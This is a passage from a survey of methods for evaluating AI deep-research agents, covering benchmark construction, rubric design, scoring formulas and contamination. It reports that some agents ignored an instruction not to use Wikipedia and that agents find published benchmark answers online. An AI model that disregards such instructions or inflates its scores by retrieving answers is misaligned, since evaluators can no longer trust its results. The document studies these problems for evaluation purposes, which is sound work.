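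The range of ability in each comparison probably matters too. The seven systems with a tau of 0.81 run from 26.3% to 67.8% on BrowseComp, whereas the nine in the table all score above 67%. With any reasonable test, it should be easier to separate weak systems from strong ones than to rank strong ones. But the five systems on LiveResearchBench also cover a wide range, and their tau was 0, so range cannot be the whole explanation.

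### From the search process to the report

A short-answer score depends only on an agent's final answer. The record of the agent's research might better predict its report score.

In *MiroEval*, a model grader scored how broadly and deeply each agent searched, how well it refined its conclusions, how critically it treated sources and how efficiently it worked. It also scored how closely the research record matched the finished report. Across 13 systems, the combined process score had a correlation of 0.88 with the quality of the reports, measured as the average of synthesis and factual accuracy. (A correlation of 1 means that the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means no linear relationship.)

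Part of that correlation arises because the process score includes credit for agreement with the report whose score it is supposed to predict. Calculated from the published averages, the correlation for the research scores alone is about 0.78. With 13 systems, the uncertainty range is about 0.4 to 0.9. OpenAI models graded both the research process and the reports' synthesis, so shared preferences may also have raised the correlation.

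Good research seems to go with good reports, but searching widely is not enough. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest for breadth of search, with 79.1 out of 100, but it scored only 58.8 for depth and came seventh on report quality. The grader also had trouble tracing the reports' main conclusions back to the research records, with scores ranging from 36.8 to 63.3, so the records left out much of what went into the reports.

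Counts of an agent's activity predict much less. *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had ten agents write reports on the same 98 Chinese financial research tasks, and two model graders scored how complete each report was. It compared reports on the same task, so that differences in difficulty between tasks could not create a correlation. One grader's completeness scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the number of searches and 0.24 with the number of pages read (both on a logarithmic scale). For the other grader's scores, the correlations were 0.18 and 0.16. Even the largest correlation accounts for only about 7% of the variation in completeness.

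Claude Opus 5.5 made an average of 53 searches and read 50 pages per report, while Gemini 3.8 Flash made 13 searches and read 5 pages. The first grader gave Claude's reports 59.5 out of 100 for completeness and Gemini's 49.9. The models differ in many other ways, so the extra reading may not explain the gap. After adjusting for differences between agents and between tasks, Wang and colleagues found that reading twice as many pages was associated with a gain of only about 0.8 points under the first grader. Under the second grader, the gain was about 0.2 points, which they could not distinguish from zero. Agents also tended to write longer reports when they read more, so even the small gain may partly reflect length.

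These results do not contradict *MiroEval*, which graded how well the agents did their research and averaged over 70 tasks, while Wang and colleagues counted how much the agents did on individual reports. Extra reading might also make a report more accurate, which a completeness score would not measure.

### When a short-answer score is still useful

Short-answer tests remain useful for screening because they take little effort to mark. Xie and colleagues needed about 4 minutes on average, and up to 30, to grade one response against a detailed rubric. A team that changes its agent every day cannot easily grade hundreds of reports after each change.

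A short-answer test works best as a screen for faults that would damage any kind of research. Yu and colleagues list several that affect both short-answer and report-writing agents, such as malformed commands, calls to tools that do not exist and searches that use a web address as the query. They also describe short-answer agents that stop before they have enough evidence or never open the pages they find. If a new version of an agent scores much lower than the old one on the same questions, one of these faults is a likely cause. A steady score does not rule out a decline in report quality, since the new version could have become worse at handling contradictions or keeping to the question without any effect on its short answers.

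Screening works less well for drawing up a shortlist of strong agents. The four agents with the highest BrowseComp scores in the table of nine include the two best report writers, GPT-5.4 and MiroThinker-H1, but also the worst, Claude Opus 4.6. The third and fourth best report writers are not among them. It is safer to set a low pass mark and then compare reports from every agent that passes.

The questions should also resemble the research that the agent will do. DR Tulu scored only 1.6% on Mind2Web 2, which would be below almost any pass mark, even though its reports were among the best from open agents. For the bus report, suitable screening questions would cover facts such as a bus's range in freezing weather or the price of a depot charger. An agent that cannot find these facts is unlikely to give the council sound advice. If it can find them, its reports are worth evaluating.

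## Choosing tasks and writing grading criteria with experts

Browsing scores are a poor guide to report quality, so evaluators have to grade reports directly. They need questions for the agents to research and criteria for grading the reports, and a mistake in either affects every score that follows.

### Where the questions come from

Evaluators can collect questions people have asked, have experts write new ones, or take a published report and work back to the question it answers.

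Real questions are the best evidence of what users want, but they are often vague or contain private information, so evaluators rewrite them heavily. Perplexity, which sells a research agent, built its benchmark *DRACO* (2026) from 1,000 of its users' requests, choosing requests where the user seemed unhappy with an earlier answer. A language model removed personal information and added details such as the user's profession, a longer time span or more companies to compare. A filter then kept only questions where several experts would agree on what makes a good answer, and 100 of these became the benchmark. The filter makes grading easier, but it probably removes some of the questions for which people most need a careful report.

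Evaluators without such records can turn to public posts. For *DailyReport* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026), annotators wrote 150 tasks based on trending topics and users' comments on platforms such as Weibo and Reddit. One task asks for the Chinese universities in the top 100 of the 2026 QS world rankings, with the strengths and weaknesses of each. Evaluators can keep the benchmark current by replacing old topics with new ones. However, what people discuss in public may differ from what they would ask an agent in private.

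Questions written by experts are clearer and easier to control for difficulty, but they may not resemble what users ask. In *DEER*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for this by counting the topics of 5,842 requests to an in-house research agent, then drawing 50 questions with a similar mix of topics from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of specialist knowledge. Experts rewrote each question as a request for a report and removed anything that gave away the answer. The topics therefore reflect real use, although the questions were originally written for an exam.

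Evaluators can build a task from a published report, which then serves as an example of a full answer. For *Deep-Reporter*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected more than 4,000 candidate reports from sources that experts considered authoritative. They kept 247 and turned each into a question, an outline and a checklist. This method makes one set of authors' choices the standard for every answer, as with the survey papers in DeepSynth-Eval. The agent may also find the original report online.

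### When an agent can find the source report

In *Wiki Live Challenge*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They asked agents to write on 100 subjects, each with a recent Wikipedia article that had passed the site's quality review, and told them not to use Wikipedia. Perplexity's agent still cited the subject's Wikipedia article for 33.8% of its statements, and an agent based on Gemini 3 Pro did so for 23.4%, while Doubao and Grok never cited it.

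The researchers discarded these statements before measuring how many of the article's facts each report covered. This stops an agent from getting credit for openly copying the article, but the agent could still use it to find good sources and cite only those. Still, access to the article did not guarantee a high score. Perplexity's remaining statements covered 29.2% of the facts, and no agent covered more than 30.8%.

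*TaxoBench* (2026) also found that leakage was common but concentrated in weak agents. In 504 runs on tasks drawn from 72 survey papers, the agents retrieved the original survey 119 times, 77 of them by Qwen's agent.

*ADRA-Bank* (2025) reports that leakage made almost no difference. Telling agents to respect a cutoff date changed their retrieval accuracy from 25.18% to 25.27%. But the test covered papers published after the source paper, not the source paper itself. It also relied on agents to obey the instruction, and several agents in *Wiki Live Challenge* ignored a similar one.

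Agents can also find published answers and grading criteria online. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) concludes that part of deep research agents' strong performance on public benchmarks comes from answers they find on the web. It recommends that all agents search the same closed collection, that companies disclose which pages their agents retrieved, and that benchmark builders restrict access to their files.

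### Live web or frozen collection

Ye and colleagues built such a closed collection from about 45,000 web pages and 6,400 PDF files. It contains pages that the original reports cite and search results for each section of those reports. As in BrowseComp-Plus, every agent searches the same unchanging material. Evaluators can also keep the source reports out of a frozen collection, which they cannot do on the live web. But an agent probably finds relevant pages more easily in a collection assembled around the answers. Evaluators also cannot use a frozen collection to test research on current events, and Ye and colleagues removed time-sensitive material from their tasks.

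*EverydayBench* (2026) checks claims against the current version of each cited web page. If a price or review count changes after the agent writes its answer, a claim that was correct can lose its support. The benchmark's developers therefore graded the same saved answers again after 20 and 30 days.

Criteria that are general enough never to go out of date can fail to detect outdated reports. *DREAM* (2026) compared current reports with reports based on outdated knowledge. For a question about TikTok's legal status in the United States, a year-old report can meet a criterion such as "identifies the relevant law". Under the fixed criteria of DeepResearch Bench, current reports scored 50.02 for comprehensiveness, and reports with knowledge only up to January 2025 scored 50.04. Under criteria that required recent facts, such as a deal in December 2025, current reports scored 79.35 and the outdated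 ones scored 44.80. However, someone has to keep updating criteria of this kind.

*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) describes a compromise for a benchmark that uses the live web. Its developers chose questions whose answers should rarely change, and they plan to regularly check by hand the 23 web addresses and 20 tasks that depend on website data. They also archive every version so that old scores can still be interpreted. For the bus report, evaluators could avoid much of the problem by stating a date in the question and accepting prices from that time.

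### How experts built ResearchRubrics

People wrote all the criteria in *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), with no drafts from language models. The benchmark has 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria, or about 26 per prompt. It took more than 2,800 hours of work, or about 28 hours per prompt and a little over an hour per criterion.

Ideas for prompts came from user forums, question-and-answer sites and brainstorming. One expert wrote each prompt and its criteria, a second reviewed them and sent them back until both were satisfied, and a third made a final independent check. The experts had strong backgrounds in science or engineering and were skilled at designing tasks. They worked only on subjects they knew but were not necessarily specialists in them, so a historian might look for different things in a history report than they did.

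The researchers labeled each task on three axes of difficulty, so that a low score could be traced to a particular kind of problem.

| Axis | Easiest level | Hardest level | The bus question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual breadth: how many subjects or sources the answer combines | One subject | More than five sources, or clearly separate fields | Hard: it combines engineering, weather, city finances and electricity supply |
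| Logical nesting: how many steps depend on earlier ones | One step | Four or more | Hard: winter range determines the routes, which determine the chargers, the cost and the advice |
| Exploration: how much the question leaves open | Everything specified | Three or more important factors unspecified | Easy if the council states its budget, routes and priorities, and hard if it does not |

Only 13 of the 101 prompts are at the hardest level for breadth and 17 for exploration, compared with 36 for nesting.

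The criteria cover explicit requirements, implicit requirements, synthesis, references, clear communication and following instructions, such as a required format. An explicit requirement is stated in the prompt. If the council asks for a comparison of electric and diesel buses, the report must compare them. An implicit requirement is something a well-informed reader would expect without asking, such as including chargers in the cost.

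### Turning criteria into a score

Each criterion in ResearchRubrics has a weight from −5 to 5. Criteria weighted 4 or 5 are mandatory, meaning a report that fails them is fundamentally flawed. Those weighted 1 to 3 are optional. Negative weights penalize faults such as false statements or irrelevant material.

A grader gives each criterion a credit of 1 if the report meets it, 0.5 if the report partly meets it and 0 if it does not. For a criterion with a negative weight, a credit of 1 means that the report has the fault. The score is

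score = sum of (weight × credit) over all criteria / sum of the positive weights

A small rubric for the bus report might produce these results:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points | Points without partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says which routes electric buses can cover in freezing weather | 5 | Met | 5 | 5 |
| Compares lifetime costs, including chargers | 4 | Partly met | 2 | 0 |
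| Explains why the two payback estimates differ | 3 | Not met | 0 | 0 |
| Opens with a clear recommendation | 2 | Met | 2 | 2 |
| Presents the manufacturer's estimate as independent | −3 | Fault present | −3 | −3 |
| Total | | | 6 | 4 |

The positive weights add up to 14, so the report scores 6/14, or 43%. Without partial credit, it would score 4/14, or 29%. Percentages from benchmarks with different rules for partial credit are therefore not directly comparable.

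The formula lets a report that fails a mandatory criterion score as well as one that meets them all. A report that met only the two mandatory criteria here, with no faults, would score (5 + 4) / 14, or 64%. A report that failed the most important criterion and met the other three would score (4 + 3 + 2) / 14, which is also 64%. Sharma and colleagues recognize this problem and recommend looking at mandatory and optional criteria separately before deciding whether to use an agent.

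### What agents missed in 2025

Sharma and colleagues graded one report per prompt from each of three commercial agents.

| Agent | Score | Score without partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 67.7% | 61.5% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 66.4% | 59.7% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 56.6% | 48.7% |

Scores fell as tasks required longer chains of dependent steps, and fell less steeply as tasks became broader. Longer reports from Gemini and OpenAI tended to score somewhat higher.

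Implicit requirements and synthesis together accounted for 45% to 50% of the criteria that the agents failed, while explicit factual retrieval and clear communication accounted for less than 20%. A category with many criteria can make up a large share of failures without being especially hard. Implicit requirements are one of the two largest categories, which probably explains part of their share. But explicit requirements are the other, so size alone is unlikely to explain why implicit ones caused so many more failures.

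The implicit requirements that agents missed were usually optional. Failures on synthesis and explicit requirements more often involved mandatory criteria, which matter more to someone who has to act on the report.

### How wording changes the verdict

Sharma and colleagues also tested how the wording of criteria affects agreement between human and model graders. Nine people graded the reports, and the researchers compared their verdicts with a model's using a measure called macro F1. For a given verdict, such as "met", precision is the share of the model's "met" verdicts that the human shared. Recall is the share of the human's "met" verdicts that the model also gave. Then

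F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of F1 over the possible verdicts, and 1 means perfect agreement. The table shows the results without partial credit.

| Reports from | Criteria without examples | Criteria with examples | Criteria expanded by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Gemini | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| OpenAI | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.53 |

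Adding short examples to a criterion helped a little. For the bus report, "considers operating conditions" becomes easier to grade as "considers operating conditions (e.g., freezing weather, steep routes)". The grader's instructions described these lists as incomplete, so a report could also get credit for a good point that wasn't listed.

Having a language model expand the criteria lowered agreement between human and model graders far more than adding examples raised it. The model was told to turn each criterion into a single sentence of about 100 words, adding facts, definitions and examples. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this changed the criteria's meaning and emphasis. If so, the human and the model were no longer grading quite the same requirement, which would help explain the low agreement. The result is a good reason not to lengthen criteria automatically, but it does not rule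 out other uses of models in writing them.

Partial credit also reduced agreement. The best model grader's macro F1 was 0.72 to 0.76 when criteria could only be met or not met, and 0.56 to 0.57 when they could also be partly met. Some of this drop is expected, because a third verdict gives graders another way to disagree. The three agents ranked in the same order either way, so partial credit added little to the comparison between them. It may still help a developer who wants to know whether an agent left out the cost comparison or only forgot the chargers.

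### One checklist for every report

Each prompt in ResearchRubrics has its own criteria, which makes it hard to compare an agent's performance across fields on a skill such as acknowledging limitations. *DEER* applies the same checklist to all 50 of its tasks. Han, Kim and colleagues started from 80 existing standards for reports in 20 fields, including guidelines for scientific papers and professional reports. A panel of experts condensed these into a taxonomy, a set of categories arranged in levels, and ten other experts reviewed it.

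The taxonomy has 7 dimensions, divided into 25 subdimensions. Five cover the quality of the report, and the other two cover its use of outside evidence, which a separate procedure checks claim by claim. The 2026 version turns the taxonomy into 101 checklist items. Some items test whether a required part is present wherever the report needs it, and others rate how well the agent wrote it.

A general checklist doesn't specify what a good report on a particular subject should contain. An item such as "the conclusions follow from the evidence" applies to the bus report, but a grader unfamiliar with buses may not know that freezing weather shortens their range. Han, Kim and colleagues therefore added expert guidance for each task. The expert who rewrote the exam question listed what a competent report should include in statements that a grader can check, and a second expert from the same field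 reviewed the list for omissions and ambiguities.

This combination allows comparisons across tasks while still accounting for each task's subject. It still depends on the quality of the guidance, since a model grader is unlikely to detect an error that the expert did not anticipate. The original exam is also public, so an agent may be able to find the question a task is based on and its answer.

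### A benchmark from a company that sells an agent

*DRACO* returns to separate criteria for each task, 39 on average. About half check facts, and the rest cover depth of analysis, presentation and citations. Perplexity worked with a data company and 26 experts, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts. For each task, one expert drafted the criteria with help from a language model, and a second expert reviewed them.

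Perplexity's agent then wrote a report for the task. If the report scored above 90%, the task or its rubric was considered too easy and went back to the first expert, which happened to about 45% of tasks. Another pair of experts made the final check and returned about 10% of the rubrics.

The scoring formula is similar to the one in ResearchRubrics, but it gives no partial credit and scores cannot fall below zero. Penalties can be much larger. They are typically 10 to 25 points outside medicine, but the penalty for dangerous medical advice can be 500 points. Because no single criterion earns more than 20 points, one dangerous recommendation can cancel the points earned by everything else in a report.

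Perplexity's agent came first on DRACO, the company's own benchmark. Perplexity controlled the tasks, the rubrics and the choice of grader, so this result needs independent confirmation. However, the company chose requests that had left its users dissatisfied and revised tasks on which its agent did well, both of which should have made the test harder for that agent. The ranking also stayed the same with graders from three different companies. But the experts used only Perplexity's agent for testing, so they could have adjusted the criteria to its style, even unintentionally. An earlier version of the agent came last of the three in ResearchRubrics, but the agents had changed by the time of DRACO, so the two results do not contradict each other.

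### Where expert criteria go wrong

A vague criterion leaves the grader to decide what it means. Under "discusses range adequately", a grader could accept almost any mention of range, whereas "gives the range in freezing weather, within 10 miles of the test result" can be checked directly. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of everyday and work-related research, experts specify units, dates and tolerances so that a grader does not need to search the web. But an overly exact criterion can penalize a valid alternative. For open-ended tasks such as recommendations, *LifeSearch* therefore grades how well a report compares the options and respects the user's constraints, instead of requiring a particular choice.

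Another common fault is double counting, where a single mistake loses marks under two criteria. To prevent this, *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial reasoning, requires every criterion to test one thing and forbids overlap between criteria. If the bus rubric contained both "gives the winter range" and "says that cold weather reduces range", a report that ignored the weather would lose marks for both.

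In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) found that even criteria written by experts often overlap. For 105 health questions from HealthBench, they had a model edit answers so that one criterion changed from met to not met, or the reverse. They then checked whether any other criterion in the same rubric changed with it. This happened for 53% of the criteria that the original answers met and 29% of those they did not. The editing model may have changed more than necessary, and the percentages may be different for research reports.

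Easy criteria can also outweigh hard ones. Suppose a rubric has 20 easy criteria worth 1 point each and two hard ones worth 5 points each. A report that meets all the easy criteria and neither of the hard ones scores 20/30, or 67%, even though the hard criteria may be why someone asked for the report. Giving the hard criteria more weight helps only if the experts judge importance correctly.

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, tested whether more essential criteria had greater weight in rubrics written by people for professional and computing tasks. They had GPT-5.5 simulate a panel of five experts and judge whether each criterion was essential. In 10 of the 48 rubrics that could be scored this way, the less essential criteria tended to have greater weight. Human experts might have disagreed with the simulated panel, so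 this result is a reason to check weights but doesn't show how many are wrong.

Asking a model to find a rubric's faults is also unreliable. Aich and colleagues deliberately damaged rubrics in eight ways, such as adding duplicates or subjective language, and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault. It was right 56.7% of the time, and it recognized only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound.

*DailyReport* reduces the influence of easy criteria by making some depend on others. It divides each task into parts and grades the facts and reasoning in a part only if the report at least partly does what that part asks. For example, if an agent lists the wrong universities, it gets no credit for a good analysis of them. The people who wrote the tasks also estimated how useful a report would be if it failed only one part, and the final rating takes these estimates into account. All 17 systems tested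 scored above 91% for following instructions, so a simple average would have hidden much of their weakness in other areas.

The remaining difficulty is the time this work takes. DailyReport took more than 500 hours for 150 tasks, or over three hours per task, even though language models helped write its criteria. ResearchRubrics took about 28 hours per prompt without such help, although the two totals may not count the same kinds of work. In DRACO, the first draft of a rubric alone typically took 45 to 60 minutes. Evaluators who use live questions also have to repeat some of this work whenever the answers change.

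## Deriving grading criteria from expert reports or from models

Experts can need many hours to write the criteria for a single question, so evaluators often look for faster methods, such as extracting criteria from an existing report or having a language model generate them. This saves most of the work, but it replaces an expert's judgment about what a good report needs with an assumption, for example that one published article contains everything important.

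### Facts that several people call for

Researchers who evaluate automatic summaries met the same problem more than twenty years ago. Two people who summarize the same articles choose different facts, and both summaries can be good. In *Evaluating Content Selection in Human- or Machine-Generated Summaries*, Passonneau and Nenkova (2003) dealt with this by using several human summaries. They divided the summaries into content units, which are single pieces of information regardless of wording, and gave more weight to units that appeared in more summaries. They called the weighted list a pyramid. If four people summarize the research on electric buses, and all four mention winter range but only one mentions noise, winter range has a weight of 4 and noise a weight of 1. *The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown) describes the weights as empirical because they come from what the summarizers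 chose to include.

In 2003, TREC, the long-running series of search evaluations, had an assessor list the "nuggets", or facts, that a good answer should contain and label each one "vital" or "okay". The assessor then read every system's answer and noted which nuggets it contained. Later researchers added the pyramid idea by weighting each nugget by how many assessors called for it.

*The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) describes how language models can do both of the assessor's jobs. TREC used this approach in its 2025 track for systems that search documents and then write an answer (*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, 2026). Several models extracted nuggets from the relevant documents and labeled them vital or okay. GPT-4.1 then decided whether an answer supported each nugget fully, partly or not at all. The score, strict vital recall, is the share of vital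 nuggets that the answer fully supports.

The automated labels, such as "vital", are weaker evidence of importance than pyramid weights because they record only a model's classification. A pyramid weight of 4 means that four people independently chose to include a fact.

### RACE, step by step

Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, had a model generate criteria for full research reports. Their benchmark has 100 tasks in 22 fields, half in English and half in Chinese. Experienced specialists proposed the tasks, and the mix of topics follows 44,019 research requests from users of a chatbot. The scoring method is RACE (Reference-based Adaptive Criteria-driven Evaluation), which works as follows:

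1. Every task has the same four dimensions: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability.
2. A model reads the task and proposes a weight for each dimension. It does this several times, and RACE uses the average.
3. The model writes criteria for each dimension that suit the task, with weights that add up to 1.
4. The model reads the report beside a reference report on the same task and scores both on every criterion.
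5. RACE combines the criterion scores into a score for each dimension, then combines the dimensions into one total for each report.
6. The final score compares the two totals:

RACE score = 100 × report's total / (report's total + reference's total)

For the bus report, the fifth step might produce these results:

| Dimension | Weight | Bus report | Reference report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.3 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
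| Insight | 0.4 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| Instruction following | 0.2 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| Readability | 0.1 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Weighted total | | 7.2 | 8.0 |

The RACE score is 100 × 7.2 / 15.2, or 47.4. A score of 50 means parity with the reference.

This formula pushes scores close together. The bus report's total is 10% lower than the reference's, but its RACE score is only 2.6 points below the 50 it would get if the totals were equal. A report with half the reference's total would still score 33.3. Dividing the RACE score by 100 minus the score recovers the ratio between the totals, which here is 47.4 / 52.6, or 0.90.

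In Du and colleagues' results, Gemini's research agent scored 48.88 and OpenAI's scored 46.98. These scores correspond to about 96% and 89% of the reference's total, which shows the difference more clearly than the 1.9-point gap does. The conversion is approximate because the published scores are averages over tasks. Du and colleagues advise readers to look at rankings and proportional differences instead of absolute values.

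### What the reference adds

Du and colleagues use a reference report because models tend to give high scores to everything when they grade each report on its own. To test RACE, they had experts score reports on 50 of the tasks, then measured how often RACE and the experts preferred the same report in a pair. Agreement was 71.3% for full RACE, 66.6% without the reference, and 68.3% when every task used the same criteria. Removing all the generated weights lowered agreement only to 71.1%, so the weighting contributes little.

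Du and colleagues selected the reference reports from the output of Gemini's research agent in April 2025, although *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls them expert reports. Their origin helps explain why the same agent scored close to 50 in Du and colleagues' results. It also means that matching them shows only that a report is about as good as one from a 2025 agent.

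Newer agents have surpassed that standard. In September 2026, Meituan's LongCat team used the same references with a newer model as the grader (*LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*). All four agents in its comparison scored above 50, from 50.21 for Gemini to 55.25 for the team's own agent. A score of 55.25 means a total about 23% higher than the reference's.

A weak reference leaves less room to separate strong reports. If the grader gives the reference 8 out of 10, a perfect report scores 10/(10 + 8), or 55.6 out of 100. The grader may mark the reference lower when it appears beside a better report, so a report could score above 55.6. Stronger references would make it easier to compare current agents, but evaluators would have to regrade old reports to compare them with new ones.

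### Extracting criteria from an expert article

Li, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *DeepResearch Bench II* that criteria taken directly from language models can produce scores that are hard to verify and biased relative to experts' scores. This criticism applies to RACE, which five of the six authors had helped develop.

One benchmark draws its criteria from articles in which experts had investigated a subject. Draft criteria were extracted automatically, put through a self-evaluation step and revised by hand, and experts then spent more than 400 hours reviewing them. The benchmark has 132 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, and 9,430 yes-or-no criteria, or about 71 per task. The expert review took about three hours per task, compared with a total of 28 hours per prompt for *ResearchRubrics*, but the three hours exclude the manual revision and the time experts had spent writing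 the articles.

The criteria cover information recall, analysis and presentation. To meet a criterion, a report must contain the required fact or inference and match any required number. The score is the share of criteria that a report meets, averaged over tasks. Agents may not use the original article. If a sentence that would satisfy a criterion cites that article, the report gets −1 for the criterion.

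The LongCat team scored the same four agents on both benchmarks:

| Agent | DeepResearch Bench (RACE) | DeepResearch Bench II, overall | Information recall | Analysis | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat | 55.25 | 51.35 | 46.42 | 60.69 | 83.13 |
| ChatGPT | 54.95 | 47.16 | 41.97 | 52.26 | 86.98 |
| Claude | 53.43 | 48.18 | 44.37 | 51.15 | 81.02 |
| Gemini | 50.21 | 46.72 | 41.75 | 51.28 | 84.81 |

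All four agents at least matched the 2025 reference reports on RACE, but each met fewer than half of the information criteria from the expert articles. The columns are not a controlled comparison because the tasks differ. Still, criteria from an expert article let a grader identify content that both the report and its reference lack, which a relative score cannot show.

The agents scored much higher on presentation than on information, yet their overall scores stayed close to their information scores. This suggests that most of the criteria concern facts, and that developers who want to improve presentation should look at the presentation scores separately. Agents have more room to improve here than on RACE, where they are already past parity. The highest score on Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II* leaderboard, which covers 130 public tasks, is 56.1%.

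Evaluators can also extract far fewer criteria per question and cover far more questions. ResearchQA has 21,400 questions with an average of about 7.5 criteria each, according to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*. Some of the criteria come from survey papers and others from a model's own knowledge.

An expert article is a safer source of facts than a model's memory, but it reflects its authors' choices, as the survey papers in *DeepSynth-Eval* do. If an article about buses gives a winter range of 150 miles and the report cites an equally sound test that found 140, the report could lose credit for a well-supported figure.

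### How much one report leaves out

*RubricAtlas*, from October 2026, tests how much the choice of report matters. Wang and colleagues collected 3,079 Chinese financial reports from 64 institutions and sorted them into 99 types, with a median of 30 reports per type. One type might contain studies of how oil and gas producers operate and what they are worth.

Language models extracted the questions that each report answered and merged equivalent questions within a type. Wang and colleagues usually dropped questions that fewer than three reports addressed, which left 921 questions. Each question has one or more required results, and each result has yes-or-no checkpoints, with 8,160 checkpoints in all.

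One question is which capabilities give an oil and gas producer an advantage over comparable firms, and whether that advantage can last. A report must name the capabilities with figures, compare them with those of named competitors, and explain what could preserve or erode the advantage. If it compares the firm with an industry average instead of named competitors, it gets zero for the comparison.

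Suppose each of these three results has three checkpoints. A report meets all three for the capabilities, scores zero for the comparison because it uses an industry average, and meets two of three for what could change the advantage. Its score for the question is (3/3 + 0 + 2/3) / 3, or 56%.

Because the criteria do not name a company or a conclusion, evaluators can reuse them for another producer. However, models may merge questions that are not equivalent. The first author, a finance graduate student, checked 297 links between original questions and their merged versions, and judged 77.8% faithful, 15.2% partly faithful and 7.1% unfaithful.

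Unlike Pyramid scoring, *RubricAtlas* gives less weight to common content. Questions that most reports of a type address have a weight of 10, and less common ones have a weight of 20, because Wang and colleagues selected the less common ones for their analytical depth. When they weighted questions by frequency instead, Claude Opus 5.5 still came first among ten agents, but Kendall's tau between the new and original rankings was only 0.78. On the common questions alone, GLM-5.3 came first. How often a question appears in the reports does not measure how much its answer matters to a reader.

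To test the effect of relying on a single expert report, Wang and colleagues kept all the agents' reports and checkpoint verdicts unchanged and removed every question that a chosen expert report had not addressed. A single expert report covered a median of 54% of the questions for its type, but the average ranged from 14% in one type to 83% in another.

Each task in *RubricAtlas* came from one of the expert reports. When Wang and colleagues graded each task using only the questions in its source report, agents scored 10.5 points higher on average. This ranking had a tau of 0.60 with the full one, so 36 of the 45 pairs of agents stayed in the same order.

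Some of this change has little to do with the particular report. Single reports mostly address common questions, and agents do better on those. Random sets with the same number of questions and mix of common and less common ones raised scores by 5.6 points, just over half of the effect. Their average tau was 0.74, but one in twenty had a tau below 0.56. A tau of 0.60 is therefore low but could still be due to chance.

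The remaining rise in scores can also be interpreted in two ways. The tasks came from the source reports, so the task wording may lead agents towards the analyses in those reports. If so, the source report's questions may fit the task better, and agents may lose points on the full set for omitting analyses that nobody requested. Wang and colleagues did not test which questions suited each task best.

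They also measured what happens when evaluators combine several randomly chosen reports:

| Expert reports per type | Share of all questions covered | Tau with the full ranking | Tau for equally many random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 79% | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 96% | 0.95 | 0.97 |

With one random report per type, a different agent came first in 24% of trials, but the leader never changed with three or more. Ten reports were enough to recover nearly all the questions and almost the same ranking, but the "full" set came from these same financial reports, so another field could need more or fewer. Wang and colleagues also filtered an existing set of questions instead of extracting new criteria from each report, so their experiment doesn't show how much scores in *DeepResearch Bench II* or *DeepSynth-Eval* would change if each task's criteria came from a different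 expert text.

For the bus report, evaluators could collect about ten studies that other cities commissioned and keep the questions that several of the studies cover. They would still have to decide which questions fit a city with cold winters and no chargers.

### Using the systems' own reports

Evaluators without suitable expert reports can extract criteria from reports by the agents they want to compare. For *FinResearchBench II*, Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) took 104 requests from users of a financial research service and collected a report on each from ten commercial systems. Language models then used the reports to write 14,450 yes-or-no criteria, about 139 per request.

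Luan and colleagues removed most of these criteria with two filters. In the consistency filter, three models graded all ten reports on each criterion, and they kept a criterion only if the three models agreed on every report, which left 3,687. The second filter removed criteria that all ten reports met or all ten failed, because these cannot distinguish between the systems. This left 2,600 criteria, an average of 25 per request.

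The consistency filter is so strict that it may have rejected many usable criteria, including some that required more interpretation. In a sample of individual verdicts, the three models agreed 85% of the time. If agreement were independent from one report to the next, only 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, of the criteria would pass, which is close to the 25.5% that did.

Removing criteria that gave every report the same result left the ranking unchanged but widened the gap between the best and worst systems from 26 to 36 percentage points. With the final criteria, Kimi scored highest at 58.6% and Perplexity lowest at 22.2%. These scores are lower than those before filtering, partly because the filter removed 1,056 criteria that every report met. They show how the systems compare but understate how much of the original list each report covered.

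Luan and colleagues also checked whether the choice of systems affected the second filter. They repeatedly applied it using only seven of the ten systems, then ranked all ten with the remaining criteria. The rankings were nearly the same as before. But the original criteria came from reports by all ten systems, so this test cannot show whether the method would be fair to a new system.

This approach is weakest when all the systems miss the same thing. If none of the ten bus reports mentions the cost of chargers, a model that reads them may never write a criterion about it. If it does write one, the second filter will remove it because every report fails it. Only 31 of the consistent criteria were failed by all ten reports, so the method seldom identified a shared omission even before this filter was applied. Luan and colleagues use "gold" to mean that the final criteria are reproducible and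 distinguish between the systems, not that each one is correct.

### Following links in Wikipedia

*DRBench Pro* extracts criteria from the links between Wikipedia articles instead of from expert reports or agents' reports. Huang and colleagues chose 48 starting articles, two in each of 24 fields. They followed links up to three steps from each one, using Claude Opus 4.8 to select the most relevant articles, and built a tree rooted at the starting article.

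Claude then grouped the main branches of each tree into three research topics with ten branches each. For each topic, it wrote one question and, for every link, a criterion for checking whether the report covered the relationship between the two linked articles. The agent sees only the question. This process produced 144 questions and 44,102 criteria, or about 306 per question.

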